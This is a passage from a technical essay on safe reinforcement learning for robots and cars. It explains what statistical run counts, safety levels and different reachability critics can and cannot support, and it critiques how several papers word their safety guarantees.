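One failure ends the streak of failure-free runs, and the engineer can't discard that failure and start again. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same claim, and the engineer has to choose that design before testing.

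The result holds only for the start state, policy and noise that produced the runs. Changing any of them can change the failure probability.

- *Start state.* Drawing the 299 starts at random gives a claim about the average start. If the controller always crashes from 0.5% of the starts and never from the rest, it still has a 22% chance of passing the test.
- *Policy.* Retraining or adjusting the policy produces a different controller. This includes changing a filter's threshold.
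- *Noise.* A clean result in simulation puts the simulated failure probability below 1%. Even the better critic in *λ-Reachability* missed far more failures on the real humanoid than in simulation.

The claim also covers only the length of the test runs, because risk accumulates over longer ones.

Published tests of trained controllers can be much smaller. The car study, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, reports a 100% collision-free rate averaged over ten random seeds. The three methods' goal-reaching rates of 100%, 90% and 70% are consistent with one run per seed. If so, the true collision rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. By comparison, Fontanari and colleagues ran their policies 4,000 times from each test state.

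### Three levels of safety

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) reviews safe methods from control theory and reinforcement learning and sorts safety requirements into three levels.

- *Level I, encouraged.* Training discourages violations with a penalty, or limits the expected total cost of a run.
- *Level II, probabilistic.* Each requirement holds with at least a stated probability.
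- *Level III, guaranteed.* Every requirement holds at every time step.

Brunke and colleagues note that practical systems often mix levels. For example, a motor's torque limit is typically a hard constraint, while a limit on the robot's position may be a soft one.

Their formula for the probabilistic level applies to each time step separately, so it doesn't give the probability that a requirement holds throughout a run. Suppose a robot meets a requirement with probability 99% at each of 100 steps. The probability that it does so throughout the run is 99% if all violations fall in the same 1% of runs, but zero if every run has exactly one violation at a random step. A safety claim about whole runs therefore needs the probability that a run has no violations.

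The safety level depends on more than the type of critic. An expected minimum margin is an average, so a policy trained to increase it has Level I safety. The car study also falls under Level I, although the theory behind its critic describes a Level III requirement. Its second training stage turns positive danger values into a cost between 0 and 1 and limits the expected discounted total of that cost to 1.

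An exact worst-case value can support a Level III safety claim for disturbances inside the stated set. A network trained against an opponent only approximates this value, so without further checks its controller has Level I safety. The region check in Hsu and colleagues' race-car filter supported a stronger safety claim because it did not rely on the trained opponent.

Repeated runs can support a Level II claim for any controller, whichever critic helped to train it. The runs test the controller directly, so 299 runs without a safety violation support the same claim whether the policy was trained on an average margin or a survival probability. That claim applies only to the conditions of those runs. The critic's value adds support only if the engineer has also tested that value against runs from many other states.

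### Matching the sentence to the critic

A complete safety claim includes the starting state, the policy, the noise, the horizon and the evidence. For the robot and the wall, it might read: "From 12 metres at 3 m/s, with full braking and brakes that slip one second in ten, fewer than 1% of simulated runs hit the wall within 20 seconds (95% confidence, no failures in 299 runs)."

The table gives example sentences for six kinds of critic. They all assume that the network has learned its target accurately, which the engineer still has to test.

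| Critic and output | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, 0.3 m | "In the noiseless simulator, the robot can stay about 0.3 m from the wall." | "The robot can stay 0.3 m from the wall on a wet floor." | The effect of noise, and a correction for the discount |
| Sampled noise, 0.3 m | "Under the training noise, the lowest margin averages at most 0.3 m." | "The robot will probably stay clear of the wall." | How often runs fail, and how badly |
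| Discounted failure indicator, 0.05 at γ = 0.99 | "At most 13.7% of runs fail within 100 steps." | "5% of runs fail." | A count of failures within a stated horizon |
| CVaR at 5%, −0.1 m | "The worst 5% of runs end 0.1 m inside the wall on average." | "No run goes more than 0.1 m into the wall." | The worst outcomes within the tail, and enough failures in the data to estimate it |
| Adversarial, 0.3 m | "Against the trained opponent, with gusts of up to 2 m/s, the robot should keep about 0.3 m of clearance." | "No gust can push the robot into the wall." | Proof that the opponent finds the worst gust, and evidence that gusts stay below 2 m/s |
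| Domain-randomised, 0.98 | "Over the simulator's mix of frictions, the average margin is about 0.98." | "The robot copes with every friction in the range." | The result for each friction, and evidence that the range matches real floors |

If a critic outputs a 5% quantile of 0.1 metres instead of a CVaR, it supports the claim "At most 5% of runs come closer than 0.1 metres."

The sentence for sampled noise gives an upper limit, because the learned value is never below the expected minimum margin. A low value is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a high value is of safety. If the value is −0.5 metres, the minimum margin averages −0.5 metres or lower, but if it is +0.5 metres, the true average could be anything up to that, including a negative number.

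### Where the wording outgrows the theorem

Safety theorems in this field usually assume deterministic dynamics or an opponent confined to a stated set. In training, a network fitted to sampled transitions replaces the exact values, and the transitions are sometimes random. Papers often still use terms such as "safe set" and "guarantee" for the trained result.

*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026), for example, learns a filter from recorded transitions without a model of the system. The filter changes the task policy's command as little as possible while limiting how fast the estimated safety value may fall. The table compares the wording of the safety claims in this paper and two others with the dynamics behind those claims.

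| Paper | Wording | Dynamics in the theorem | What the critic learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* | "upper bound of future constraint violation under disturbances" | An opponent picks the worst disturbance | Single recorded transitions from real driving |
| Kim and Kim | "preserving safety guarantees" | Deterministic, with the control entering linearly | Single simulated transitions, including some from a hopping robot |
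| *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* | "safety certificates in high-dimensional systems" | Deterministic | Exact simulations of a known model |

The mismatch is most direct in the car study, where the theoretical operator includes a worst case over disturbances but the training target does not. Suppose one manoeuvre in ten met a patch of ice and ended at a margin of −1, while the other nine ended at +1. The operator gives −1. Training on the recorded transitions gives 0.8, which is not an upper bound on the violation because it indicates no violation when one manoeuvre in ten violated the constraint.

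The researchers do not comment on this change when they describe the training, but they list unseen extreme manoeuvres and imperfect state estimates among the problems that future work on uncertainty should address. Still, real recorded disturbances are better than none, and the critic only has to guide the training of another policy, which the researchers then tested on a real car.

Those tests show more about the policy than about the critic. In the simulation, all three methods avoided every collision, including one whose cost used only the present margin. With the critic, 100% of runs finished the manoeuvre and reached the target, compared with 70% without it. The paper also compares the methods' safety using the critic's own value, which favours policies trained on that value. The real-car comparison includes separate measures, and on these the trained policy stayed further from both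 the obstacle and instability than a conventional planner and controller.

*The hopping robot.* Kim and Kim claim that their critic converges to the exact safety value "in the exact setting". They train two networks, one for the value and one for how the value changes under each command. Their proofs show that each network's update converges if the other's output is held fixed. In training, both networks change at once. Kim and Kim slow the changes so that the two can improve together, but their proofs don't cover this joint training.

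Kim and Kim compared the learned value with the exact one for a simple system with position and velocity, and the two agreed closely at four time steps. This is good evidence that the method works where its assumptions hold. The hopping robot violates those assumptions because its motion changes abruptly whenever its foot hits or leaves the ground. Kim and Kim argue that the filter's good results on the robot show that the assumptions are "practically valid".

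The results show that the filter is useful, since the hopping robot earned more reward and failed much less often during training with the filter than with the baselines. But they don't show that the value's sign is right for the hopping robot, and fewer failures are Level I evidence. In a separate check over a million filtering steps, the optimisation inside the filter had no solution on 0.23% of steps for the hopping robot and on none for the other systems. On those steps, the filter uses the command that raises the estimated value fastest, which avoids failure only if the estimate is good enough.

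Random dynamics would cause a further problem because the scale of the margin would start to matter. The randomness in these experiments came from the commands, which each transition records, so the critic could account for it. On a wet floor, the critic would average over slips and grips. In one task, the margin is the lower of a distance and an angle. The researchers note that the different scales did no harm, but that might not hold with random outcomes.

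The wording about certificates in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* is a prediction about what the method makes possible, and the body of the paper is more careful. It describes the learning procedure as approximate dynamic programming because the targets come from exact simulations of a known model, not from interaction with an unknown system. It adds that the link to reinforcement learning becomes direct only when sampled trajectories and learned policies replace these steps.

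The theorem there preserves the meaning of the sign exactly, but this is hard to maintain with a network. In the infinite-horizon version, the discount multiplies the margin, so a margin far in the future shrinks to zero. For the avoidance problem, every safe state has a value of exactly zero and every unsafe state has a value below zero, so a tiny network error in either direction can misclassify a state. The engineer can add a tolerance, but at γ = 0.99 a state 500 steps before a crash 1 metre deep has a value of −0.7 centimetres, so a tolerance of 1 centimetre would accept it as safe.

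*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* has a similar gap, because it interprets the sign of the value as if the dynamics were deterministic, even though its equations have random transitions.

When outcomes are random, a positive average margin does not show that a state is probably safe, as the three-action example illustrated. This misreading can enter later, when someone uses the critic. In deterministic theory, a filter determines whether a state is safe by checking whether V(s) ≥ 0. With random outcomes, a user may keep the same check and only change "safe" to "probably safe".

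### Wording that keeps the assumptions visible

In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) write that when the dynamics are random, the update returns an expected maximum cost along a trajectory, which is "not useful or well-defined for hard constraint tasks". They set the cost to zero in acceptable states and to a positive value in failed ones, and they reason that a random policy will probably have some chance of a violation from most states.

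The value can differ from the expected maximum cost once a run has failed and may go on to fail more deeply. Before that, the cost is zero, so the maximum changes nothing and can be taken before or after the average. Suppose a robot is half a metre inside a wall and, after one more uneventful step, either recovers or ends 1 metre inside, with equal probability. The expected maximum depth is 0.75 metres, but the update gives 0.5. Ending each run at its first failure removes the difference.

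If the cost is never negative, an exact value of zero means that a violation has probability zero, even when the dynamics are random. The states with value zero are then a "safe set" in the strict sense, although the set may be empty. This no longer holds if a program also accepts values up to a small tolerance, because a rare deep violation can still give a small average depth.

For random dynamics, Ganai and colleagues recommend replacing the cost with an indicator of failure, so that the value becomes the lowest achievable probability of a violation. They also list the kind of noise that each main work in their survey covers. Five of the seven works that learn without a model of the dynamics cover no noise. The list shows which assumptions are common in the theory, but not how often a claim goes beyond them.

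Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) also write in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that pure reinforcement learning methods "do not directly inherit the rigorous safety and robustness guarantees" of reachability analysis. Their method assigns a cost only to time spent in the target or failure set, and they prove that the sign of the resulting value is exact for deterministic systems. They describe their experiments as empirical support for this theory.

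*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate for a deterministic system as a function that is zero or more only in acceptable states, where from every state with a value of zero or more, some control keeps the value from falling below zero. A footnote adds that these properties establish safety "if they hold", and that checking them may not be easy. When the dynamics are random and the hazard is stationary, as with a drone whose motor can fail at any moment, no function can meet this definition, because no control prevents the failure.

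Wang and colleagues also call learned reachability the natural choice for a system that engineers can access only as a black box. This is reasonable advice for finding a candidate certificate, but the trained network remains a candidate until someone proves that the conditions hold. The definition covers every state in the set, and experiments on a black box test only the states that someone tries, so 299 clean runs are not a proof.
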